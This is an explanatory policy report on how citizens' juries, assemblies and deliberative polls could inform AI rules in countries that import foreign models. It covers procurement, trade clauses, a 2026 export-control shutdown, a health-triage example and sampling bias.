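# Can Deliberative Public Input Shape AI Rules in Countries That Import AI?

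## What deliberative public input is and what it means to import AI

In deliberative public input, people get time to study and debate an issue before they say what the government should do. An organiser brings together a group of ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, lets them question experts, and passes their judgement to whoever has to decide. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. Governments have used mini-publics on electoral reform, abortion law, hospital sites and city budgets.

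Rules for artificial intelligence are a newer subject, and an awkward one in most countries because the models behind the chatbots and scoring systems people use come mainly from American and Chinese companies. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its 2026 AI Index, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. A health ministry in Malawi or Peru may decide whether its clinics can use one of these models, but it had no say in the training data or in which questions the model refuses. Governments have also seldom asked the people who will live with such decisions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has recorded 733 deliberative processes between 1979 and 2023. Its *Innovative public participation* reports that 96% of them took place in member states.

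### Four formats

The citizens' jury is the oldest of the four best-known formats. Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised it in 1971 while writing a doctoral thesis on social ethics. He founded the Jefferson Center three years later to refine it, according to the center's *Our History*. A small group hears witnesses over several days and then makes recommendations. Crosby's juries had 12 to 24 members and met on consecutive days. Canadian and Australian organisers later preferred groups of about 40 and spread the meetings over several weekends to give members more time to learn.

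The format closest to the subject of AI is the consensus conference, developed in 1987 by the Danish Board of Technology, which the government had set up to assess new technologies. A lay panel spends a preparatory weekend learning about a technology and writing its own questions. It then puts them to experts, withdraws to write a joint report, and presents that report to the experts and to politicians with the press present. The board held more than 20 of these conferences before the government dissolved it in 2011, by the count of Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation.

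James Fishkin, an American political scientist, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes how a random sample answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing papers, spends a weekend in moderated small groups and in sessions with competing experts, and then answers the same questions again. The citizens' assembly came last, in British Columbia in 2004, when the province wanted people other than party politicians to design a new electoral system. It is the largest commitment of the four, often lasting most of a year.

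The averages in this table come from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, written for the OECD in 2020.

| Format | People | Meeting time | Output | Processes behind the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Joint recommendations | 115 |
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4 days over 2 weeks | Joint report, normally by consensus | 19 |
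| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Opinions before and after | 14 |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Detailed recommendations, usually put to a vote | 6 |

Organisers use the names loosely. A wave of citizens' juries around 2000 gave the term a poor reputation in Britain, which is probably why many later British juries were called assemblies. Česnulaitytė therefore moved five self-described assemblies into the jury row. The size and length of a process are a better guide to its type than its name.

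All four differ from a consultation, in which a ministry publishes a draft and invites comments. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė note in their assessment of the OECD's cases that people who respond to open invitations tend to be older, male, well educated, affluent and urban. Groups with a direct stake in the decision also tend to dominate. An ordinary opinion poll avoids this self-selection because the pollster picks the sample. But respondents answer on the spot, and few people have a considered view on whether a bank should let a foreign model score loan applications.

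A deliberative poll uses the same kind of sample as an ordinary poll but adds a weekend of study. When 226 people in Porto Alegre, Brazil, discussed civil service careers in 2009, the share who wanted pay rises to depend on years of service fell from 66% to 49%, while support for rewarding productivity hardly moved (69% to 71%). A minister can learn from such figures how opinion changed, but not what a rule should say. A jury or an assembly supplies the wording, but it is usually too small for its votes to reliably estimate what the whole country would think.

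### From the question to the official reply

The commissioner of a deliberative process is the body that orders it, pays for it and sets its question. It may be a ministry, a city, a charity or a company. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė recommend a question that leaves several answers open and states the trade-offs, and they warn against convening people to approve what officials have already decided. Their guidance also rules out yes-or-no questions, but the South Korean government asked one in 2017, when it convened 471 people to consider whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They said yes after three days, and building resumed. A narrow question is not necessarily rigged.

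The greater danger is wording that settles the main point in advance. "How should hospitals introduce AI diagnosis?", for example, leaves no room to answer that they should not. But Caluwaerts and Reuchamps observe in *Evaluating citizens' assemblies* that the more open the agenda-setting, the harder it becomes to get politicians to act on the result.

Organisers usually recruit members through a two-stage lottery. They send invitations to between 10,000 and 30,000 people picked at random, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, and then draw the members from those who accept, using quotas to match the population in age, sex, location and similar traits. *Mini publics lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* gives acceptance rates of only 3% for the G1000, a Belgian citizens' summit, and 7% for the British Columbia assembly, and about a third of the people then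 selected for each did not turn up. Quotas can correct for the volunteers' age or schooling, but they do little about other differences between people who accept and people who decline. Paying members or covering their travel costs helps slightly, and organisers did one or the other in 57% of the OECD's cases.

The briefing comes next, and it is where the organiser has the most influence over what members know. Experts appeared in person in 79% of the OECD's cases, but members had the right to ask for further information or invite speakers in only 35%. Without that right, a group has no easy way to find out what the organiser left out.

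Members talk mostly in small groups, where a facilitator keeps the discussion moving and encourages quiet members to speak. Confident and educated speakers can still dominate, and members may feel pressure from parties, lobby groups or the press. Caluwaerts and Reuchamps warn that repeated straw polls strengthen whichever side began with a majority, and that an opening vote can make people too embarrassed to change their positions later.

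The group normally produces a set of recommendations that have passed a support threshold, often around 75%. High agreement is common. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which three quarters of proposals won the support of more than 90% of members. That may reflect real persuasion, but vague wording and tired members would produce the same figure. A report that includes minority views is therefore more informative than one that records only consensus.

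In the last step, the commissioner either responds to the recommendations or fails to. Nearly all mini-publics are advisory. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that officials discussed the recommendations face to face with members in 66% of cases. They had data on what happened afterwards for only 55 of 289 processes. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those 55, and none in six of them. Governments that acted have more reason to leave a record than those that shelved the report, so the rate across all 289 could be much lower. DemocracyNext advises organisers to name, before the group meets, the officials who must receive and answer the recommendations.

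### Three tests of legitimacy

Citizens who did not take part in a deliberation need a reason to respect its results. Caluwaerts and Reuchamps sort the possible reasons into input, throughput and output, and these categories reduce to three simple tests.

- **Who was included?** The people whom the decision affects should have had a real chance of taking part, and the group should resemble them.
- **Was the process fair?** This covers the question, the evidence, the chance to speak and freedom from outside pressure. (Caluwaerts and Reuchamps place the question and the evidence under input, but both are in the organiser's hands and raise the same worry about steering.)
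- **Did the result have consequences?** At the least, the decision-maker should have given a reasoned reply; at most, a rule changed.

A process can pass one test and fail another. A process with a perfectly drawn sample is still unfair if the briefing is one-sided, and an open consultation that attracted only lobbyists may still change a law. The third test requires checking whether public input caused the government's decision. A government that adopts a recommendation it had already planned to follow has shown less responsiveness than one that rejects a recommendation and explains why. Powerful people can interfere at any point. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* (2025) identifies opportunities for capture in all three phases that Caluwaerts and Reuchamps distinguish.

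### How common the practice is in Africa

The OECD's figures exaggerate the gap in deliberative processes between its members and other countries. Its database includes only processes that a public authority commissioned, with randomly selected participants and at least a day of discussion. This excludes most deliberative polls, because academics tend to run them. In the 2020 data, Česnulaitytė found seven processes outside the member states, all deliberative polls, in Argentina, Brazil, China and Mongolia. Stanford University counts over 150 deliberative polls in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions.

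*Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke, 2026), a paper for the research institute DemocracyNext, lists citizens' juries or assemblies in four African countries (The Gambia, Malawi, Mali and Uganda) and deliberative polls or citizen dialogues in seven (Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania, Togo and Uganda). That makes ten countries in total, since Uganda is in both groups. The paper also lists national dialogues in 24 countries, but these bring together parties, unions, armed groups and traditional leaders to settle a political crisis, and are not mini-publics.

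Organisers of most of the African processes chose people to fit set criteria (purposive selection), either alone or in combination with random selection. Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke attribute this largely to a lack of population data and name Malawi and The Gambia as the exceptions, which relied on a lottery alone. Another of their examples also seems to be an exception, since a 2022 poll on virtual reality platforms in four African countries drew a probability sample, though only from active social media users.

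Uganda's first citizens' jury, also held in 2022, used purposive selection. Its fifteen members spent two days considering whether researchers should have access to electronic medical records. The organisers chose people with different experiences of health care, including people living with HIV, clinic staff and students. A lottery for fifteen seats could easily have missed the patients with most to lose from a leak. But the organisers decided who would represent the public, and outsiders cannot check that decision as they could check a lottery.

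Public deliberation is not new in these countries. In Botswana's kgotla, any adult may speak before the chief seeks consensus. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda have the baraza, a community meeting led by chiefs or elders. Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke see these customs as a foundation for assemblies, but concede that political elites can capture them too.

### What it means to import AI

An AI-importing country is one whose people and institutions rely mainly on AI models that organisations abroad develop and control. This is a matter of degree. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats a country's control over AI as a continuum and divides it into control over data, compute (the chips and data centres that run the models), the models themselves, and the norms that govern them. For example, a state can keep its health records at home and write its own AI law while its clinics send every query to a server overseas.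 *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers.

How a country gets access to a model also matters. If a ministry uses a model through the developer's online service, the developer can change or withdraw it. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, will keep running on the ministry's own machines, though the foreign developer still made most of the choices that shaped it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises dependent states to test regularly whether their security-critical services could switch from online frontier models (the most capable available) to open-weight models hosted at home.

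India and Brazil develop some of their own AI but still depend on foreign developers for the most capable systems. The Indian company Sarvam AI trains models for Indian languages, Maritaca AI trains them for Brazilian Portuguese, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points to Brazilian efforts to build a national AI infrastructure. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) finds that advanced model development and large-scale compute are concentrated in a small number of countries, even as more governments pursue their own AI programmes. Those programmes are partly a response to the values that come with imported models. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, the push for domestic AI in South Korea and Taiwan grew partly out of how dominant firms' models answered politically charged questions.

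Whether a country belongs to the Global South is a poor guide to whether it imports AI. The term loosely covers the mostly lower-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, many of them former colonies. It has some use for comparing averages, since Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) puts AI use at 15.4% in the Global South and 27.5% in the Global North. But China, which many governments count as part of the Global South, is the second-largest source of notable models. Norway and Singapore are rich and use AI heavily (48.6% and 63.4% of people in March 2026), yet Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* lists both among the countries that reached high adoption without developing frontier models.

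AI also suits some importing countries better than others. The earlier Microsoft report found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, AI use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for developers to train on. If ministries in Norway and Malawi license the same model, the Malawian ministry has much less reason to expect it to work well in the language most Malawians speak.

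## Which AI rules an importing country can set

An importing country has little say over how a foreign company builds an AI model, but it has considerable control over how the model is used at home. Organisations that put a model to use, such as a bank scoring loan applications or a ministry answering citizens' questions, are called deployers. They usually have offices, staff and licences in the country, so a regulator can inspect and fine them. Most developers, the companies that build the models, have much less there to inspect.

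Domestic decisions are those a state can make alone. They cover what public bodies buy and how they use AI, how companies must protect personal data, who pays for harm, what rules apply in health or banking, and what duties deployers have. Shared decisions need the cooperation of a developer or other governments. They include testing in local languages, incident reporting, and the conditions a foreign company must meet to sell its product. Foreign decisions are those the importing state does not control. They cover what data a model is trained on, which values it is trained to follow, and when the developer releases or withdraws it.

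Chesterman (2026) divides power over AI in a similar way in *Architecture Without an Architect*. He argues that states have strong powers over markets, infrastructure and firms, while a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Unlike Malawi, the United States can use its power over firms to influence the models themselves, because many of the leading developers are American.

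### Domestic powers that governments rarely use

Most governments have only partly used the powers they hold alone. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) assessed how 135 countries governed AI between November 2023 and September 2025. Of these, 126 had made some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score for putting it into practice was 35 out of 100. In the areas the index reviewed, 22% of active policies in the Global South were binding, compared with 58% in the Global North. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body.

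Vilas Dhar, who runs an American foundation and wrote a foreword to the index, argues that poorer countries lack bargaining power rather than legal skill, because they "must regulate technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace". That explains why a small country might hesitate to impose conditions on a foreign developer, but not why fewer than one in five countries require their own government to disclose the algorithms it uses, since a government needs no leverage over OpenAI to publish a list of them. The other foreword, by Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), points to shortages of money, infrastructure and people who can evaluate the technology, which seems a better explanation for gaps of this kind.

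Public purchasing is probably the most useful of the domestic powers, since governments mostly deal with AI as customers. But Opp notes that AI rarely enters public services through a single national decision. It accumulates through procurement systems, vendor platforms and office software. A ministry may acquire a language model because its supplier added one to a program the ministry already licenses. This is also a problem for public input, because a citizens' jury cannot deliberate on whether hospitals should adopt AI diagnosis if nobody notices them adopting it.

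Dependence on foreign cloud services limits what a data protection law can achieve. A parliament can order hospitals to keep patient records in the country, but they then need local computers that can run the AI model. The research firm Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China account for roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Even the European Union relies on outside providers for 70% of its cloud computing. In a poorer country with a strict storage rule, hospitals may be able to use only a weaker model, or none.

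Many governments also borrow their rules from the EU AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes this spread of European standards, often called the Brussels effect, and the objections that social norms and economies differ and that the borrowing country may have too few officials to enforce the rules. A government that copies the EU's list of high-risk uses also decides which uses count as high-risk before consulting its citizens, who could reasonably choose differently. The African Union's non-binding 2024 strategy, for example, includes environmental damage and the loss of indigenous knowledge among the main risks, alongside more familiar ones such as bias and unemployment.

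Donors also have some influence. UNDP alone works on AI in more than 50 countries, and its help includes support for national strategies. This can supply expertise that a ministry could not otherwise afford, but it also gives the funder a say in what the ministry works on first. AI literacy is the strongest area in the index, with active policies in 106 countries. Dhar, himself a funder, concedes that funders shape priorities, and argues that they have preferred training courses and conferences to oversight bodies and routes for redress, partly because courses are easier to measure and less contested.

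### Shared decisions and the limits in trade agreements

A ministry can have its own nurses and teachers test a finished product in local languages such as Chichewa or Quechua, and refuse to buy it if the answers are poor. Improving the answers is much harder without the company that trained the model. Adams and colleagues found that governments increasingly recognise the need for AI in local languages but do not require developers to provide it. Incident reporting is also limited without the developer's help. A regulator can order every clinic to report dangerous answers, but only the developer is likely to know whether the same fault has appeared in other countries.

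A state can also make market access conditional on testing or reporting. This works only if the company would rather comply than leave, and a company loses little by leaving a market that brings in little revenue.

Recent trade agreements limit the conditions that a country may set. Indonesia signed one with the United States in February 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, summarises Article 3.4 as barring Indonesia from requiring American companies to share their technology, manufacturing methods, source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of entering its market. The last phrase could plausibly cover a model's trained parameters and the records of what went into its training.

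Sources disagree about how much this restricts regulators. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argues that the agreement stops Indonesian authorities and independent experts from reviewing algorithms and source code as a condition of market access. Laksonomics, a personal website explaining the treaty article by article, notes an exception for specific regulatory or judicial needs, with safeguards. If that reading is right, an inspector could demand material to investigate why one chatbot missed a stroke, but the health ministry could not require every foreign developer to hand over its code before selling anything. Two months before Indonesia signed the agreement, a policy brief from ERIA (2025), a research institute for Southeast and East Asia, reported that governments in the region, including Indonesia's, still required access to source code in some circumstances, including public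 procurement.

The practical loss from the clause may be smaller than either side implies. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from training, so its source code reveals little about how it will answer a patient. Testers can learn a lot by asking the finished product thousands of questions. The clause matters more when an investigator needs to know why the model gave a bad answer.

Another article could affect attempts by importing countries to act together. Indonesia must consult the United States before it concludes a digital trade agreement with a third country that could jeopardise essential American interests. Malaysia accepted a similar clause in October 2025. Its trade minister told reporters that this was "just consultation" (Malay Mail, 2025), and the ministry, MITI, maintains in its own explanation that Washington gains no power to compel any decision. That seems right on paper,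 but the treaty text, on the website of the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, also sets the American tariff on Malaysian goods, so Malaysia has a strong reason to listen if Washington objects. Malaysia also agreed to drop an existing contribution requirement for American cloud and social media providers, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Global agreements offer importing countries little help for now. In 2024 the United Nations found that a hundred states belonged to none of seven leading international initiatives on AI governance, a figure Chesterman cites. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations signed a text on sharing AI's benefits, but governments could not agree on how to regulate AI. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Devex, *The global south demands a voice on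 AI at India summit*, 2026).

### June 2026, when two models disappeared abroad

The American government showed in June 2026 how little control foreign users have over their access to AI models. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with weaker safeguards, to a small number of cybersecurity partners. Three days later it received an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

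The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the danger and said other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. American organisations had started to regain access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners.

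Users abroad had no part in any of this. *America Switched Off My AI* (2026) is a first-hand account by a paying customer in South Africa, who opened the program on 13 June and found a message that the model was not available. In Britain, Nolan reports, the member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and the consultancy Tata had announced a plan to train 50,000 employees on Anthropic's models the day before the order, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

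The immediate damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, too short a time for a hospital to have built much around it, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. The precedent is more worrying, because there is no obvious reason such an order couldn't cover older models too.

The model returned with a new filter that Anthropic had worked on with the American government. The filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A programmer in Nairobi now had to accept a trade-off between security and convenience that Anthropic and the American government had chosen. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests.

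In the same month, OpenAI delayed the general release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime, even though the president's executive order of 2 June disclaimed one. The government has kept the resulting framework for new models secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same author, listed several gaps, including that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A health minister in Lima therefore has no published rule to consult on whether next year's model will be available.

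### AI laws in Brazil, Peru, Nigeria and Kenya

Brazil has spent years on a general AI law but still did not have one on 5 November 2026, when the main bill, PL 2338/2023, was before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. According to Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, the bill would require AI developers to pay copyright owners. Since most of those developers are foreign, Brazil would have to persuade or force foreign companies to pay and to keep selling in Brazil afterwards.

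A separate bill on AI and consumers, which a committee of the Chamber approved in June 2026, relies more on domestic powers. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) lists transparency duties, a right to human review of automated decisions, deletion of personal data and audits for discrimination. Brazilian regulators could enforce most of this against a local bank. The right to human review still depends on details that people care about, such as how soon the review must happen and whether the reviewer has the time and authority to overrule the decision.

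Peru has a binding AI law, which Dhar calls one of the most comprehensive in the Global South. He also praises Uruguay for giving platform workers the right to organise against the systems that manage them. Both examples show that a smaller importing country can regulate how AI is used, but neither gives the country control over what a foreign developer trains or when it withdraws a model.

Nigeria's House of Representatives passed four combined AI bills at second reading on 3 December 2024, and Okolo and Raji describe them as still pending in their 2026 chapter. One of the four, HB 942, includes principles such as fairness and privacy, along with risk assessment and penalties. Okolo and Raji find that it lacks the technical and legal detail to put its principles into effect. It also does not sort systems by level of risk, so someone still has to decide which uses deserve the closest checks.

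Kenya's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023, which the chapter also describes as pending, would take the unusual approach of creating a society to promote ethical AI and robotics and requiring licences for these technologies. Critics quoted in the chapter consider this approach narrow and its means of enforcement weak. Licensing could give Kenya some control over local deployers, but deciding what applicants must prove to get a licence would be difficult.

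These laws are unfinished, which is inconvenient for companies and regulators but also an opportunity for public input to count. Legislatures that have not yet decided which uses of AI to forbid can still consult the public before they do.

### A health ministry buys a triage chatbot

Suppose a health ministry wants a chatbot that tells patients, based on their symptoms, whether to stay at home, visit a clinic or go to hospital. A local vendor offers one built on an American model that it accesses over the internet. The ministry and the others involved then face at least eleven decisions.

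| Decision | Who can take it | What limits the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clinics should use a chatbot for triage | Health ministry | Shortage of nurses and doctors |
| Whether a nurse must confirm the advice | Health ministry | Staff and cost |
| How cautious the advice should be | Health ministry, through its contract with the vendor | How reliably the model follows instructions |
| Where the vendor may store patient records | Parliament or the data protection authority | Few local data centres; trade clauses on data transfers |
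| Who compensates a patient after harmful advice | Parliament and the courts | Difficulty of collecting money from a company abroad |
| How well the chatbot must work in each language | Ministry sets the standard; vendor and developer must meet it | Little digital text in some languages |
| Who hears about dangerous failures | Ministry for its own clinics; developer for failures elsewhere | The developer's willingness to share reports |
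| Whether inspectors may examine the model | Government and developer together | Source-code clauses; trade secrets |
| What data the model learns from | Developer | The ministry can only choose another model |
| Which medical questions the model refuses | Developer; the vendor can add further refusals | The vendor usually cannot remove the developer's own |
| When the model changes or disappears | Developer and its home government | The ministry can only prepare a replacement |

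The ministry can settle the first two on its own, and both matter more to most patients than where the model comes from. The choice about caution is less obvious. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 patients have an emergency. On a cautious setting, the chatbot catches 19 of them but also sends 200 people to hospital unnecessarily. On a looser setting, it catches 16 and sends 60 unnecessarily. Doctors can estimate these numbers, but they can't say how many unnecessary trips are acceptable to avoid missing one emergency, especially where a trip costs a day's wages. A citizens' jury could reasonably decide that, and the ministry could write the answer into the contract.

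Language testing needs more cooperation, but the ministry has options even without it. If the chatbot performs well in English and badly in Chichewa, the ministry could keep Chichewa speakers with a nurse while it presses the vendor for improvements. That would protect patients from bad advice, but speakers of Chichewa, the national language, would then wait longer than English speakers. The ministry might prefer to delay the launch for everyone until the gap closes. Public input would be useful for this choice too, and the ministry can act on it without the developer's agreement.

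The ministry can only prepare a fallback in case the developer or its government withdraws the model. It might pay for a second supplier, keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines, or make sure nurses still know the paper protocol. *Sovereign by necessity?* recommends regular switching tests, which would show whether the fallback works in practice.

A commissioner can use a table like this to decide what to ask a mini-public. Citizens could usefully discuss when a nurse must step in, but asking them what data the model should learn from would probably waste their time unless a developer has agreed beforehand to respond.

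### How much power buyers have

Okolo and Raji argue that importing countries mostly follow rules set elsewhere. Large companies build models on data that underrepresents the rest of the world, and those models become the standards that others must use, whatever their needs. Language and medical content are plausible examples of areas where needs differ. A country may pass a good fairness law and still find that every available product has the same weakness.

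Brazil's recent experience is more encouraging. In early December 2026, its lower house considered a bill to give the competition authority more power over large technology platforms. *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) reported on 1 December that the United States was increasing its trade pressure. By 3 December the house had passed the bill, which would also stop platforms from favouring their own products (Vilanova, 2026, *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*; Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*). The pressure did not prevent that vote, but the Senate has yet to vote and could weaken the bill. Brazil also has more than 200 million people, so a company that would accept its terms might reject the same terms in a smaller market such as Malawi.

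A large market gives a country influence over a developer, but much less over a foreign government that invokes national security. Anthropic's revenue in India had doubled since October 2025, so the company had a strong commercial reason to keep Indian customers happy, yet its users there lost Fable 5 on the same day as the customer in South Africa. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that such unilateral control by Washington could push allies to depend less on American AI over time. That would be a real loss for the United States, but a slow one, and it would not help a hospital that has already lost its software.

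Smaller countries would have to bargain together. Lacina Koné, who leads the pan-African organisation Smart Africa, told Devex that no African country can provide the computing, talent and money for AI alone. Opp wants coalitions of countries that adopt AI rather than build it. After the June shutdown, the German politician Sergey Lagodinsky called for the EU to pool computing with Canada, Singapore and others. Shared purchasing looks like the most practical way for poorer states to cooperate. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, for example, could write the same Swahili test and incident-reporting clause into their health contracts. A developer would then need to do the work only once to gain all three as customers.

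So far these group arrangements are mostly proposals, and each government would be tempted to leave if a company offered it a discount. The rule-taker view is right about the models and, for small countries acting alone, about most conditions on developers, but it is much less convincing about how AI is used. Foreign companies don't prevent a health ministry from publishing a list of its AI systems, keeping a nurse in charge of triage or asking patients what they would accept.

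## How elites gain influence over who takes part and what is said

A health ministry that consults patients about a triage chatbot has to recruit them and appoint someone to lead the discussion. Both tasks leave room for elite capture, in which powerful people steer a participatory process toward their own interests. A district official can leave a village they consider troublesome off the list organisers use to select participants. A discussion leader can record the conclusion they prefer instead of the one the group reached.

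The best evidence on elite influence comes from meetings about land, oil money and village services. Choosing participants and running a discussion are much the same tasks when the subject is AI, although organisers may be more tempted to do both online.

### Drawing lots without a population register

The usual two-stage lottery needs a list of people or addresses, which organisers in many poorer countries do not have. The North Bank Region Citizens' Assembly, which met for five days in The Gambia in October 2025, is a good example of how to manage without one. Two non-profit organisations, the Great Green Wall Frontline Initiative and Civic, commissioned it to consider how the region could restore its land and natural habitats while creating better livelihoods. DemocracyNext gave technical help, and the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, provided money.

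According to Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke, coordinators in the region's seven districts listed all the villages in their area, and the organisers drew village names from a hat. Villages where the Frontline Initiative already worked were included automatically, because recommendations could take effect there soonest. Recruiters then went door to door in 42 villages and built a pool of more than 200 people. A program called Panelot picked 30 members and five alternates from this pool, using quotas for age, gender, occupation and district. Ten of those picked declined, and the organisers drew replacements by hand.

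This was a serious attempt at a lottery. It seems to have reached people who don't usually come to open meetings, since the facilitators reported that most members had never taken part in anything similar. But several steps were not random, and each gave someone a chance to influence the result.

The coordinators decided which places counted as villages. One of them could have dropped a hostile settlement or forgotten a remote hamlet of herders, and the people there would have had no chance of selection. Villages with Frontline Initiative projects were entered automatically, so their residents had better odds than anyone else in the region, and they also had reasons to think well of the group running the assembly. A health ministry would create the same problem if it recruited from clinics already trying out its chatbot. Those patients would know the tool best, but they might be reluctant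 to criticise a clinic they depend on.

Who gets recruited at the door depends largely on the recruiter. A midday visit misses people working in the fields, and a village head may suggest which families to see. Village size also affects a person's chance of being recruited. More than 200 people from 42 villages is about five per village. If recruiters aimed for five everywhere, an adult in a village of 100 adults had a 1 in 20 chance of joining the pool once the village was drawn, compared with 1 in 200 in a village of 1,000. Organisers can even this out by giving larger villages more entries in the draw, but they need at least a rough head count to do it.

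The ten replacements made up a third of the assembly. Outsiders cannot rerun a draw done by hand to check it, even though it can be as random as one done by software. It would be safer to have the software rank the replacements in advance and to call them in that order.

Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke report no tampering at any of these points. An oversight group included representatives of government, civil society and traditional leaders, and the organisers paid an independent research centre, CepRass, to observe the process and evaluate it against agreed principles, including those on selection. Missing data did limit the quotas. The organisers could not set one for disability, and they had to match members to the national population because they had no suitable figures for the North Bank. If the region is poorer or older than The Gambia as a whole, an assembly that met every quota would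 still have misrepresented it slightly.

Who takes part also depends on which of the people chosen in the draw can attend. The organisers agreed dates with the members to avoid farm work and religious observances, arranged sessions around caring duties, and provided transport. A ministry that meets in the capital at harvest time will lose farmers and mothers, even if it doesn't intend to exclude anyone.

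Most weak points in a village lottery are easy to fix. Organisers can compare the village list with census maps and read it aloud at a public meeting, where people who know the area could notice if a coordinator had left out villages to shape the result. They can give recruiters a rule, such as visiting every tenth house, and send them back in the evening to houses where nobody answered. They can also record how many people refused in each place.

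Organisers in Malawi held their lottery in market places, which attract a broad mix of residents but probably few people who are housebound. For two juries on agricultural research in Mali in 2010, a public recruitment drive identified about 1,000 farmers and food producers, and a steering committee of 15 institutions selected 50 for each jury. The jurors came from Mali, Senegal, Burkina Faso and Benin. The committee published its criteria, and an independent panel of eight people oversaw the process. As with Uganda's jury, hand-picking could secure places for people whom a lottery might miss. But institutions with an interest in agricultural research were choosing the people who would judge it, and published criteria may not have been enough to keep the selection fair.

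### People an online panel leaves out

Leaving people out distorts a result only if they would have answered differently. Survey researchers call the distortion coverage bias and calculate it as follows:

Coverage bias = share of people left out × (average answer of those covered − average answer of those left out)

Suppose a ministry asks an online panel whether patients would accept triage by a chatbot with no nurse involved, in a country where 40% of adults are offline. If 70% of online adults would accept it but only 40% of offline adults would, the panel reports 70% support when the true national figure is 58%, a bias of 0.40 × (70 − 40) = 12 percentage points. A ministry that had promised to go ahead if two thirds of the public agreed would then do so without that support.

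A bigger panel would not close the 12-point gap. With 4,000 members instead of 400, the ministry would get a more precise estimate of what online adults think. Quotas for age and district might not close the gap either, because a 60-year-old farmer who uses the internet every day may have quite different views on chatbots from the farmer next door who has never been online.

The ministry also cannot calculate the bias from the panel alone, because it never hears from the people who are missing. It would have to interview some of them in person. Even 100 interviews would estimate the offline figure to within about 10 points. Offline adults are 40% of the population, so that adds only about 4 points of uncertainty to the national figure.

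Online recruitment is more defensible when the users of a product are the people whose views matter. The 2022 poll on virtual reality platforms in four African countries sampled active social media users, who were plausible customers. But a clinic or bank can use AI to make decisions about patients or loan applicants who have never used a computer. A ministry that is keen on chatbots could get a favourable answer by recruiting through an app, without excluding any critic by name.

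The same formula applies to gaps in face-to-face recruitment. Organisers of a climate assembly planned for Cape Town in 2026 wanted 60 to 100 members, but as of March they were still working out how to sample the city's informal settlements. Residents there probably think differently about climate policy from people in formal housing. If so, leaving them out would shift the result.

### Why thirty jurors are not a survey

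Even with a perfect lottery, a small group's views can differ considerably from the public's by chance. On a question that divides the public about evenly, a random sample of 30 has a margin of error of 18 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. If 18 of 30 jurors (60%) back a rule, support in the population could plausibly be between 42% and 78%.

To save on travel, pollsters recruiting larger samples usually pick several people from each village or neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. The intra-cluster correlation measures this resemblance. At 0, neighbours are no more alike than strangers, and at 1 they all give the same answer, so interviewing a second one adds nothing. Suppose a pollster recruits 400 people, four from each of 100 villages, and the correlation is 0.16. The design effect, which is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, is 1 +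 (4 − 1) × 0.16 = 1.48. Dividing 400 by 1.48 gives an effective sample of about 270 people and a margin of error of 6 points.
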